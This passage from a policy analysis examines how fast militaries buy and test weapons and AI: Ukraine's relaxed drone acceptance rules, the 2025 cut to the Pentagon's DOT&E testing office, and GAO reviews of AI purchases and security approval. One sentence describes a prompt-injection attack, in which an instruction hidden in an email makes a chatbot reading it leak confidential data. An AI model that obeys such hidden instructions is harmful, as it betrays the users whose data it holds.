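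The government dismantled these procedures in stages, by cabinet resolution under martial law. In November 2022 it adopted special rules for wartime purchases, and imports of drones and parts became easier from February 2023 (Ukraine's Ministry of Economy, *Government simplifies imports of military goods*, 2023). In December 2024 the government amended the wartime rules to simplify codification, the step that enters a product in the military's catalogue so that units can order it (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*). The same month, it let commanders buy tactical drones without complicated approvals (Kyiv Independent, *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones, electronic warfare equipment*). Units can now also buy motors, batteries and other parts directly (UNN, *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and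 EW for the front*).

Ukraine's largest cut was to inspection. State representatives no longer have to be present when the military accepts a tactical drone. The contractor issues a quality certificate for each drone and is responsible for its accuracy, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*. Manufacturers also write and approve their own technical specifications, according to sk.ua's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*.

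This kind of certificate verifies that a drone matches what its maker promised, but not that it can find a Russian truck through jamming. Ukraine has in effect moved that second check, validation, to the front line. An operator who loses ten drones in a morning tells the company, often by text message, and its engineers change the radio frequency or the antenna. Companies also have a financial reason to respond. In 2025 Ukraine opened an online market where units spend points earned from strikes confirmed on video, so a company whose drones miss loses customers.

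Ukraine had seven drone makers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in his ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for about $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each, after buying more than 1.5 million the year before. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

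The rule changes did not cause all of this. A country fighting for its survival, with billions to spend on drones, would have attracted manufacturers under almost any procedure. But shorter procedures help startups more than they help established arms companies, because a startup that waits months for its first order may run out of money.

### What the drones get wrong

Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. Jamming, weather, inexperience and bad workmanship all contribute, and it is usually impossible to tell afterwards which was responsible, because the wreckage is in areas under Russian fire. This weakens the maker's certificate, since a company can be held responsible for a defect such as a bad solder joint only if somebody finds it.

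Still, the case against long tests for such drones is strong, as the formula from the cargo drone example shows. Suppose 20 percent of a new drone's attacks succeed, and six months of testing would raise that to 30 percent. The tested drone would need 18 months, including the testing, to match the total successful attacks of one sent straight to the front. If Russian jammers can defeat either drone within three months, it never catches up. But a two-week trial that produced the same improvement would be better than no test, because the tested drone would catch up in six weeks.

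In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies accused a member of parliament and several officials of inflating the prices in drone and jammer contracts and taking kickbacks of up to 30 percent. Corrupt officials had also exploited slower, more centralized buying, so the quick rules didn't create the problem. But letting many local buyers sign contracts makes prices harder to compare.

Ukraine has been more cautious with ammunition than with drones. According to *Ministry of Defence changes approach to codification and speeds up arms procurement*, its simplified procedure drops duplicate demonstration tests. That is a much smaller step than accepting the manufacturer's word. In late 2024 the military had to withdraw mortar rounds from the front, reportedly about 100,000, because many did not explode or fell short. A faulty mortar round is more dangerous than a faulty drone, which wastes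 $600 and a few minutes, because a round that lands short may kill the people it was meant to protect.

Ukraine's government has also restored some order. In April 2026 it adopted a procedure for buying innovative products that is meant to end their "unsystematic and uncontrolled arrival" at combat units, according to *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026), published by the national anti-corruption agency (NACP). The procedure is itself simplified and allows the ministry to buy such products quickly. The government apparently concluded that the lack of a legal route had become a problem.

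### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Jamming is worst close to the target, so Ukrainian companies have added software that steers the drone for the last few hundred meters. The operator flies the drone by radio, picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on. The software then tracks the vehicle's image and keeps steering even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These are rough figures from people close to the industry, but even half that gain would matter more than fixing most defects a quality inspector could find.

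The simplified acceptance rules cover tactical drones as a class, so the maker's certificate is presumably enough for these drones too. The certificate is weak evidence that learned software works. A drone can match its specification exactly while its tracking program switches from a moving truck to the shadow beside it. This risk is tolerable because a person has already chosen the target and the drone is close to it. If the software loses the truck, the drone will most likely hit bare ground in an area that most civilians have left. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction in its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

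The same evidence would be far too weak for a drone that searched a town and chose its own targets, because an operator would no longer make the judgments that the certificate does not cover.

### American attempts to copy this

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", as Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Its funding was uncertain from the start. By the deadline, the program had delivered hundreds of vehicles, according to press reports.

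Replicator relied on the same kind of weapon as Ukraine, but in different circumstances. No American unit was using the drones in battle every day and reporting problems to the factory, and a war over Taiwan would require longer-range vehicles that cost much more than $600. In July 2025 Hegseth moved closer to Ukraine's approach by letting field commanders buy and test small drones themselves and telling the services to treat them as consumable supplies, like ammunition. This should get drones to units sooner, but exercises can provide only part of the feedback that Ukraine gets from facing Russian jammers in battle.

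The Pentagon's October 2026 counter-drone directive aims to speed up approvals. It orders officials to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. A joint task force will hold technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all the services' weapon safety reviews, which extends the idea of reciprocity in Hegseth's AI strategy. The directive also seeks to cut the time needed to get authority to operate from months to days or weeks for systems that have already been tested and validated. Much of this reduces paperwork without reducing the evidence required.

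A corrected version in November told senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials should consider the harm a refusal can cause, which the Marine Corps failed to do in 2005. But officials who must explain every refusal, and not the approvals that go badly, will tend to approve. Recording jammers and interceptors that malfunctioned as well would correct this bias.

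The setting also leaves less room for error than eastern Ukraine. The directive covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where a jammer can disturb other people's radios and an interceptor flies in the same airspace as airliners. Safety and spectrum reviews exist largely to protect those people. Unauthorized drones over American bases have so far raised fears mainly of spying, so a month's delay there usually does much less harm than it did on an Iraqi road.

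### When a waiver pays, and what that means for AI

The trucks and the drones shared several features that made speed worth its drawbacks, and at least some military uses of AI lack most of those features.

| Condition | MRAPs | Ukraine's attack drones | Office chatbot | AI that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent threat that people understand | Yes | Yes | No | In some wars |
| Cheap, replaceable item | No | Yes | Yes | The software is, but what it helps to destroy is not |
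| Failures harm few people | Mostly | Mostly | Usually | No |
| Fast feedback from users | Partly | Yes | Yes, if somebody records errors | Seldom |
| Waiting costs lives | Yes | Yes | No | In some wars |

The MRAP was not cheap or easy to replace, and it succeeded to the extent it did because the Pentagon kept the blast test. The other conditions mattered more for the drones, for which Ukraine gave up nearly all inspection. The fewer of these conditions a system meets, the more evidence a buyer should want before using it.

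Sullivan thinks the biggest difference between the MRAP and ordinary programs was that existing technology could meet its requirements. Other programs could copy the government's good decisions, such as keeping requirements minimal and making companies compete, but not the MRAP's top priority and nearly unlimited money. AI that summarizes documents is existing technology, since millions of people use it every day, but AI that can tell a military vehicle from a school bus in a bombed city may not be, even if the same model writes well. The middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's permanent fast route, also depends on technology that is nearly ready.

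Office uses of AI meet enough of the conditions to justify a quick start. They aren't very urgent, but mistakes are mostly minor and easy to correct. Bad soldering usually affects one drone or one batch, whereas a faulty model update reaches every user on the same day, and they may all make the same mistake. Starting with a few hundred users for a week would limit that risk with almost no delay.

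Ukrainian-style terminal guidance meets nearly all the conditions as long as a person picks the target. Drone defense meets them at a base attacked every night, but it meets them less well beside a civilian airport.

Targeting aids are the hardest case. A slow manual process may get soldiers killed, which is a real argument for fielding an aid early. But a mistake may kill civilians or friendly troops without the unit ever finding out, so front-line use can't replace testing here as it does for Ukraine's drones. The MRAP program suggests a better way to save time, which is to run the one test that covers the deadly failure before first use and let the other tests overlap with service. For a targeting aid, that test could use recordings of past scenes, including schools, hospitals and friendly vehicles, where people have already established what was there. If the recordings exist, the test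 might take days.

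## The Pentagon's testing office and the question of what causes delay

DOT&E, the office that judged the armored trucks' tests, lost most of its staff in 2025. Hegseth ordered the cut that May, arguing in part that the office slowed weapons delivery. That claim is easier to check than most in this debate, because DOT&E and outside auditors have studied what makes weapons programs late.

### What the office does

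Each service runs operational tests through its own test agency. DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the tests and sends its own evaluation to the Secretary and Congress. It must oversee every major program and can add others. From fiscal 2010 to 2014, DOT&E approved 620 test documents and rejected 14, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015).

Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5. Until then the services had largely judged the weapons they themselves wanted to buy. A program manager has to protect cost and schedule, and GAO notes that postponing a hard test can spare a program unwelcome scrutiny. Congress therefore gave the job to a civilian whom the President appoints and who answers to the Secretary. In 1986 it added live-fire testing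 to the office's duties. An Air Force colonel, James Burton, had struggled for years to make the Army fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

A second opinion can be useful even when the first testers are competent. In one Navy test of a system that helps helicopters aim missiles at small, fast boats, the average result met the requirement. DOT&E pushed for an analysis that separated the results by condition, which showed that the system fell well short in some conditions.

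The office can't block production of a bad weapon, though. The Secretary may order full production even after a damning report, and DOT&E existed throughout the years when the Army failed to act on Patriot's test results.

### The order of May 2025

In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that impaired the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior executives on leave immediately, and ended contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that he said in a video that the change would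 get troops what they need faster.

Most of that saving can't come from salaries. The order removed 96 authorized civilian posts, which would cost $24 million a year even at $250,000 each in pay and benefits. The rest would have to come from contracts and other work the office pays others to do. Some of that support resumed after about two months, so the real saving is probably smaller than Hegseth's figure. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reports that when she asked for the analysis behind the order, the Pentagon cited its internal review but supplied no study.

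Some officials told reporters that the cut had a different motive. *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* (Bertrand) reported that the order came shortly after DOT&E had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defense system, on its oversight list. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited sources who thought the listing had at least partly triggered the cut. The sources are anonymous, and the timing alone proves little. Hegseth's stated reason could still be correct whatever his motive was.

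### What makes programs late

DOT&E has studied the causes of delay three times. In 2011 it examined 67 major programs that had run late or far over budget, and its director, Gilmore, described the study in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. In 2014 it widened the study to 115 programs, each at least six months late, and published the results in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). It updated the work in 2017, and the Army figures are in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018).

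| Study | Programs | Tests found a fault that needed fixing | Trouble running the tests | Trouble running the tests was the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 67 | 56 | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | 115 | 87 | 26 | 0 |
| 2017, Army only | 39 | 31 | 4 | 0 |

"Trouble running the tests" means something went wrong with the test, not the weapon, such as a missing target, a busy range or a broken instrument. Most programs had several causes of delay. In 2014, 72 of the 115 also had funding, scheduling or management problems, and 61 had problems with manufacturing, software or integration.

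The Army's Spider, a networked munition that replaces older land mines, is a typical example of the most common cause of delay. Developmental testers checked it against its technical requirements but paid little attention to whether soldiers could use it. In operational tests from 2005 on, soldiers couldn't operate it or keep it running, partly because its control software was too complicated. The Army improved the software and the training, and Spider finally passed in November 2012. The decision on full production came seven years late, but approving it earlier would have given units a munition they couldn't use.

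These studies have weaknesses. The claim that testing was never the only cause of delay rests on how DOT&E classified a single program. In 2011 DOT&E found that testing alone had delayed one program, an Army battlefield network called FBCB2, whose test unit had deployed. By 2014 it listed a second cause for that delay.

The office also measured delay by formal decisions, which can come late without holding up equipment. The longest delay it recorded, 15 years, was in the decision on full production of the Patriot PAC-3 missile, which had missed some requirements in a 2002 test. The Army kept buying the missiles and used them in Iraq. The decision on the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but this didn't affect deliveries. These cases don't show that the testing law kept weapons from troops.

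DOT&E also examined why some delays were longer than others, but it overstated its findings when it wrote that faults found in testing significantly affected the length of a delay. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were none, and DOT&E treated values below about 0.10 as significant. It got 0.001 for manufacturing and software problems, 0.08 for funding and management problems, and 0.11 for faults found in operational testing. The values for faults found in developmental testing and for trouble running tests were above 0.30. So the evidence is strong for manufacturing and software problems, but only suggestive for faults found in operational testing. Only 26 programs had trouble running tests, so the study could have missed a moderate effect there.

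Finally, DOT&E looked only at programs that were already late. Without on-time programs for comparison, it couldn't determine how much testing raises the chance of a delay. It did find that people spent the delays mostly fixing problems.

### Evidence from outside the office

One objection is that DOT&E was judging itself, so it had reason to attribute delays to faulty weapons instead of awkward tests.

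The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned a separate study in 2011 because program officials had complained that testers imposed excessive demands. The study team interviewed senior leaders on both sides and found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. This finding is more convincing than DOT&E's own study because it came from the side that had complained. But it relies on opinions given in interviews, and it doesn't rule out exceptions.

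In 2015, GAO, which answers to Congress rather than the Pentagon, asked the services which of the 454 programs that DOT&E had overseen in the previous five years had had serious disputes with the office. They named 42. GAO studied ten of the worst and concluded that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten. Most of these disputes had caused little delay or added expense. Military officials disagreed with some of GAO's judgments, saying that DOT&E had sometimes asked for more testing than it needed or than programs could afford.

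The stakes were much larger in three of the ten. DOT&E wanted the Navy to run a shock trial on the new aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, exploding a large charge underwater at some distance from the ship. The Navy wanted to wait for the second ship of the class. GAO reported that the trial could delay the *Ford*'s deployment by one to six months, while waiting would delay the results by five to seven years, when changes to later ships would be harder. The Navy ran the trial in 2021, and the ship first deployed in 2022. Problems with its new equipment, such as the weapons elevators, had delayed the ship for much longer.

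The second dispute was about money. DOT&E wanted to test a destroyer's new defenses on an unmanned ship because firing realistic missiles at a crewed one is too dangerous. Doing so would add $320 million to $470 million, though DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The third dispute, over the F-35 fighter, also involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Such large sums are unusual. Gilmore's review of 78 programs found that operational testing cost an average of 0.65 percent of a program's acquisition spending, or $65 million for a $10 billion program.

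### When testing did add time

Testing does sometimes slow a program by itself, and the Navy has had the most trouble. In the 2014 study, 16 of the Navy's 43 late programs had difficulty running tests, compared with 10 of the other 72 late programs. Navy tests need ships, crews and realistic target missiles, which are often unavailable.

The THAAD missile-defense system had both kinds of delay. Its first six intercept attempts failed, each for a different reason, and the program stopped flight tests for five years to redesign the missile. When flights resumed, the Missile Defense Agency couldn't produce target missiles fast enough, and in 2008 and 2009 two targets failed. The Army received THAAD ten years later than originally planned, but only two years later than a 2006 plan had set. The faulty interceptor therefore seems to have caused about eight years of the delay, and the shortage of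 targets much of the last two.

More money for targets and ranges would produce more target missiles, which firing evaluators doesn't do. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill might also help by creating regional test hubs and a central register of test facilities across the country, including private and university ones.

A smaller staff is more likely to help with slow approvals. Service officials told GAO in 2015 that DOT&E took too long to approve test plans, and that its senior officials sometimes rejected plans its junior staff had agreed to. Removing a layer of management could fix the second problem. But the law still requires DOT&E to approve the test plans of programs on its list, and having fewer reviewers could easily lengthen the wait.

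### The office after the cut

Reports of the cut's size range from about half to three-quarters because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. GAO's June 2026 audit lists authorized civilian posts by area, and these total only 89 before the cut.

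| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The 37 missing posts probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganization abolished. One covered networks, space and missile defense, and the other covered policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The gap between 106 civilians and 82 is harder to explain, though some people may have already agreed to leave under the government's resignation offers that spring.

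The cut to 30 civilians therefore removed 76 percent of authorized civilian posts, 72 percent of filled ones, or 63 percent of civilians by the defense official's count. Defense One reported a cut of about half because it also counted military staff. With them included, the office went from 94 people to 45. GAO's table also shows 45, but that figure counts only civilian posts, after the office had regained some of them.

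The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO's count, which covers only operational testing, fell from 251 to 152. Some programs left the list because their testing was complete or the services had canceled or merged them. DOT&E dropped others that it decided no longer needed oversight. The list had shrunk before, from an average of 315 programs a year in the early 2010s, so a shorter list doesn't prove neglect. But the staff shrank faster than the list. The office had about two programs per authorized post before the cut and nearly four in January 2026.

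DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had been given more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. They had also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work at IDA, which keeps the data. GAO credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes but found that it had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

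### The middle tier of acquisition

The action officers also worried that the services might avoid testing by choosing a different purchasing process. Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 as a faster alternative to the standard route. Its rapid prototyping programs should field a working prototype within five years, and its rapid fielding programs should start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. Both kinds of program skip many of the standard reviews.

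Middle-tier programs also fall outside the testing law's definition of a major program, so the ban on full production before operational testing doesn't automatically apply to them. If the army bought its cargo drone this way, DOT&E would oversee the tests only if its director chose to add the drone to the office's oversight list. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programs. In February 2026 the list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier programs.

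The 15 covered projects are 14 percent of the total by number, which may understate the coverage if they are among the largest and riskiest. Many middle-tier projects are prototypes that few soldiers will ever use, and testing those like a new fighter would defeat the purpose of the middle tier. The danger is that a large program could start as a prototype and grow into a fleet without ever being required to undergo independent testing. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should require some form of oversight for the middle tier.

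### Has the cut caused a failure?

Nobody appears to have traced a fielded weapon's failure to the cut. Defense News noted in July 2026 that GAO had identified a risk, not a confirmed case. Critics had strong reasons to name a case if they knew of one, but a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published in August, quotes GAO at length on the risks and describes no such failure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

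This is weak evidence that the cut is harmless, because weapons take years to go from testing to units. About a decade passed between the end of reliability growth in the 1990s and the Defense Science Board's report on the results. The staff specifically fear "undocumented" shortfalls, meaning faults that nobody records before troops receive the weapon. Investigators might later blame such a fault on a bad design without learning that nobody had read the test plan.

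DOT&E found that the Army's new rifle, the XM7, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. According to POGO, the office then took the rifle off its list for operational testing in August 2025 and kept it only for live-fire testing. The Army can still test and improve the rifle on its own, but it has less reason to expect that anyone else will check the results.

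A former senior defense official told Defense One that a smaller DOT&E is unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do the testing, and that a change in testing standards would be more serious. The first point is the best argument for the cut, but it depends on the services keeping their own testers, and Warren and Norcross's letter refers to the services cutting their testing staff.

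The department has said little in reply, giving GAO only technical comments. Congress had ordered a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, and the office had not delivered it by May. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence while concentrating on its legal duties. Hegseth gave a broader defense in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed programs so that troops don't go without weapons they need. That is a reasonable trade if the programs fail before the weapons reach troops, but if the faults surface only in combat, the policy has increased both risks.

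On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The department said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to POGO (2026), although the files themselves were still on the site in mid-August. The unclassified reports contain much of the public evidence on whether American weapons work. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

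### Testing earlier and in smaller steps

The Pentagon could also keep the evidence and get it sooner. To that end, GAO recommended in December 2025 that it test earlier and repeatedly, and collect opinions from users throughout. In 2008, the Defense Science Board similarly urged developmental and operational testers to plan together and share their data.

Early involvement is meant to catch faults like Spider's. If soldiers had tried the control software on a laptop while programmers were still writing it, they could have reported within an afternoon that it was confusing. In the 2014 study, operational testing revealed problems in 49 of the 115 late programs. Early testers can also object to a requirement that nobody could test.

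Repeated testing works best for software, including AI models that developers update every few months, because engineers can focus on what changed in each release and rerun the old tests automatically.

GAO also recommends digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. For the cargo drone, they could simulate ten thousand landings in different winds and temperatures, then fly forty real ones in the conditions where the model's predictions were least certain. If the real landings matched the predictions, they could trust the model for conditions in between. If all forty took place on mild days, its predictions for the cold ridge would still be guesses. In the destroyer dispute, the Navy wanted to rely partly on simulation, and DOT&E objected that without the unmanned ship there would be too little real data to check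 the simulation against.

Better statistics can shorten tests too. Suppose the army wants 95 percent confidence that the drone lands within 5 meters of its mark at least nine times out of ten. If testers record only hits and misses, they need 29 landings without a miss, because 0.9 to the 29th power is just under 5 percent. If they measure the distance each time, and the distances follow a bell curve, ten landings can be enough. The drone passes if the average distance plus 2.36 standard deviations is under 5 meters, so it would pass with an average of 2 meters and a standard deviation of 1 meter. DOT&E has found that such measurements can cut the size of a test by half or more. The method fails if the errors don't follow the curve, as when a drone lands accurately for weeks and then its vision model picks a snow-covered roof.

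The department fully accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to Warren and Norcross. Quade's plans for DOT&E nevertheless look much like GAO's recommendations. He wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, check models rigorously against physical tests, and use data from a system's whole life.

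Such testing needs more skill from the overseers. They have to judge whether a contractor's data are good enough to replace a government test, and whether a model is accurate in conditions where nobody has flown. Quade himself wrote that the work requires "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise". GAO suggested that Congress consider a government-owned store for test data, so that the office wouldn't depend on a contractor's. It also suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority to decide how many people the office needs. The 2026 defense authorization act already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Those duties would grow if the Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons became law.

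## What has slowed the government's purchases of AI

Most late weapons programs were delayed by problems with the weapon itself. AI could be different, because agencies often buy finished commercial products, which leaves less to fix, and a company may release its next model before officials have approved the last one. If safety rules are the main cause of delay for any kind of purchase, it should be AI.

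### Thirteen purchases and six obstacles

The best evidence is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the rest of the government.

The auditors chose the 13 cases to include a mix of technologies, contract types and stages of development, after searching published inventories of AI uses, news stories and a classified Pentagon list of more than 200 AI activities. The four Pentagon cases were Maven, which finds possible targets in imagery; an Air Force chatbot; targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle; and Project Linchpin, which supplies the Army with AI infrastructure and testing. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and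 interviewed the officials in charge, as well as officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. They kept the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, grouped the most common into six areas, and confirmed that all five faced them.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few experts | Cybersecurity officials lacked data scientists and finished purchasing tasks late |
| Rights to data and software | The disaster agency FEMA couldn't share its AI damage assessments with state partners |
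| Slow purchasing procedures | VA leaders said a contract can take two years to award |
| Vague requirements and contract terms | Maven's managers couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries |
| No settled way to test AI | Federal standards officials said no well-defined universal tests exist |
| Unclear prices | Vendors' proposals for the XM-30 software included fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

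None of the six obstacles is a safety or ethics rule. The closest is testing, but officials complained that they lacked good methods, and nobody is on record as complaining that they had to test too much. Price alone could stop a purchase. The Army rejected the XM-30 proposal, whose fees would have exceeded $500 million a year.

People who blame red tape are partly right, because purchasing procedures are rules too. VA leaders blamed delays on market-research requirements and an approval process that can take a year, and said that at this pace agencies were no longer buying innovation. These rules exist mainly to protect taxpayers and competing bidders. The Trump administration is cutting them as well. In April 2025 the President ordered officials to strip the government's main purchasing regulation of most provisions that no law requires. That cut targets a delay that officials reported,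 but GAO did its main work before the new text took effect, so its review can't show whether the cut helped.

Two of the purchases went wrong because agencies rushed them. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Maven's managers then found they had no contract terms to enforce, and they have been adding performance requirements since. FEMA used an existing contract to get generative AI that would help towns draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. The existing contract gave FEMA no right to make the vendor test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

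GAO could have missed the effect of a safety rule. It kept only the problems that most of the five agencies raised, so it would have dropped a complaint about Directive 3000.09, which binds only the Pentagon. Every case it studied also had a contract, so it would have missed any company that gave up before getting one. In a separate GAO review, VA listed difficulty complying with federal policies among its AI problems, along with budgets, hiring and data security. Safety rules may therefore have slowed particular projects, but they are unlikely to be the main reason agencies in general buy AI slowly.

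### Authority to operate

GAO also does not list network approval among its six obstacles. It mentions approval only as a step that the White House budget office requires before an agency puts an AI system into use. Other evidence suggests that network approval causes serious delays at the Pentagon.

The traditional process follows a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the cargo drone's control software, it would go roughly like this. The program office describes the system and rates how much harm a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do. That rating determines which security controls the software needs, from a catalogue of hundreds. One control might be to encrypt the radio link, and another to lock out a user after several wrong passwords. Engineers put the controls in place and document them. Assessors check them by reading the documents,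 interviewing staff and scanning the software for known weaknesses. The program office writes a plan to fix any problems they find. A senior official reads the file and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, the official signs an authority to operate, traditionally for up to three years, and the program office keeps monitoring the system. A significant change to the software can mean another review.

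Slow authorization can fairly be called a barrier to the government's purchases of AI. A single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The paper cites a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a time under six months. If developers released a new model every three months, a model that took 12 to 18 months to authorize would be four to six releases old when it entered service.

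But it is a security rule. The assessors would check whether an intruder could take over the drone through its radio link, but not whether the drone can tell a snow-covered roof from a field, so a drone that couldn't would pass. Kane and Chaudhry likewise distinguish security accreditation from what they call capability evaluation, which establishes whether a system does what its vendor claims, in what conditions, and how it fails. The two sometimes overlap. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email so that a chatbot reading it gives away confidential data. This security flaw comes from the model's behavior, and assessors working from a list of controls for ordinary software might miss it.

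The Pentagon has been trying to speed up its security approval of software since 2025. Its Software Fast Track, announced that spring, asks vendors for security evidence up front, including a list of their software's components, and uses automated tools to review it. In September 2025 the department announced a new framework to replace the traditional one. The new framework relies more on automation and on monitoring software continuously while it runs. Continuous monitoring suits AI models better than a single inspection, because the inspected version soon goes out of date. Congress has also written into law continuous authorization and reciprocity, under which the services accept one another's approvals.

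There is little sign so far that this has saved time. Kane and Chaudhry report that, despite "reciprocity", the second service often still repeats the whole review. They want provisional security approval to become the default for models that change often, as long as a separate test of whether the model works stays in place. That seems right, because the security approval process never produced much evidence about the quality of the AI, so speeding it up loses almost none.

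The Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted software, one of its faster procedures, took effect in September 2026. It encourages programmers to use AI, but Harper reports that it classes AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-written change to a function that affects security or safety. Units must check that performance benchmarks are good enough before they deploy an AI capability and keep monitoring it afterwards. Programmers must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to write or test the software. Keeping such a record during the work takes much less work than reconstructing evidence years after delivery, as Britain had to try to do for the Chinook's software.

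### An office with three people

If a safety or ethics office were slowing the Pentagon's AI, it would most likely be the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department issued a plan with 64 tasks, from writing tools to appointing people in each service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026, reports that officials said the division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers.

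According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI.

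Under the 2022 plan, the three-person central office writes guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. The plan doesn't give the office the job of approving each use of AI. That job could have slowed adoption, because the Pentagon knew of 378 uses in February 2026, or 126 for each person in the office, and three people could not have kept up.

Guidance can still slow people down if they have to follow it. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four respondents knew of no requirement for their project that matched the department's responsible-AI principles. Four said their offices had not identified the project's operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project's output after deployment. GAO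 acknowledges that ten hand-picked projects can't represent the whole department, but the rules were already having little effect on several of them half a year before Hegseth's strategy.

The shortage of staff may have caused delays. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the council's long break they ran into problems that working together would have helped solve. The Air Force had trouble getting other services' methods while it set up its own oversight system, and the Marine Corps had no responsible-AI tools on its classified networks (Bot Mutiny). So each service had to work some of this out by itself. This supports Kapusta and colleagues' view that unclear requirements were one cause of slow adoption, though the evidence is only what officials told auditors.

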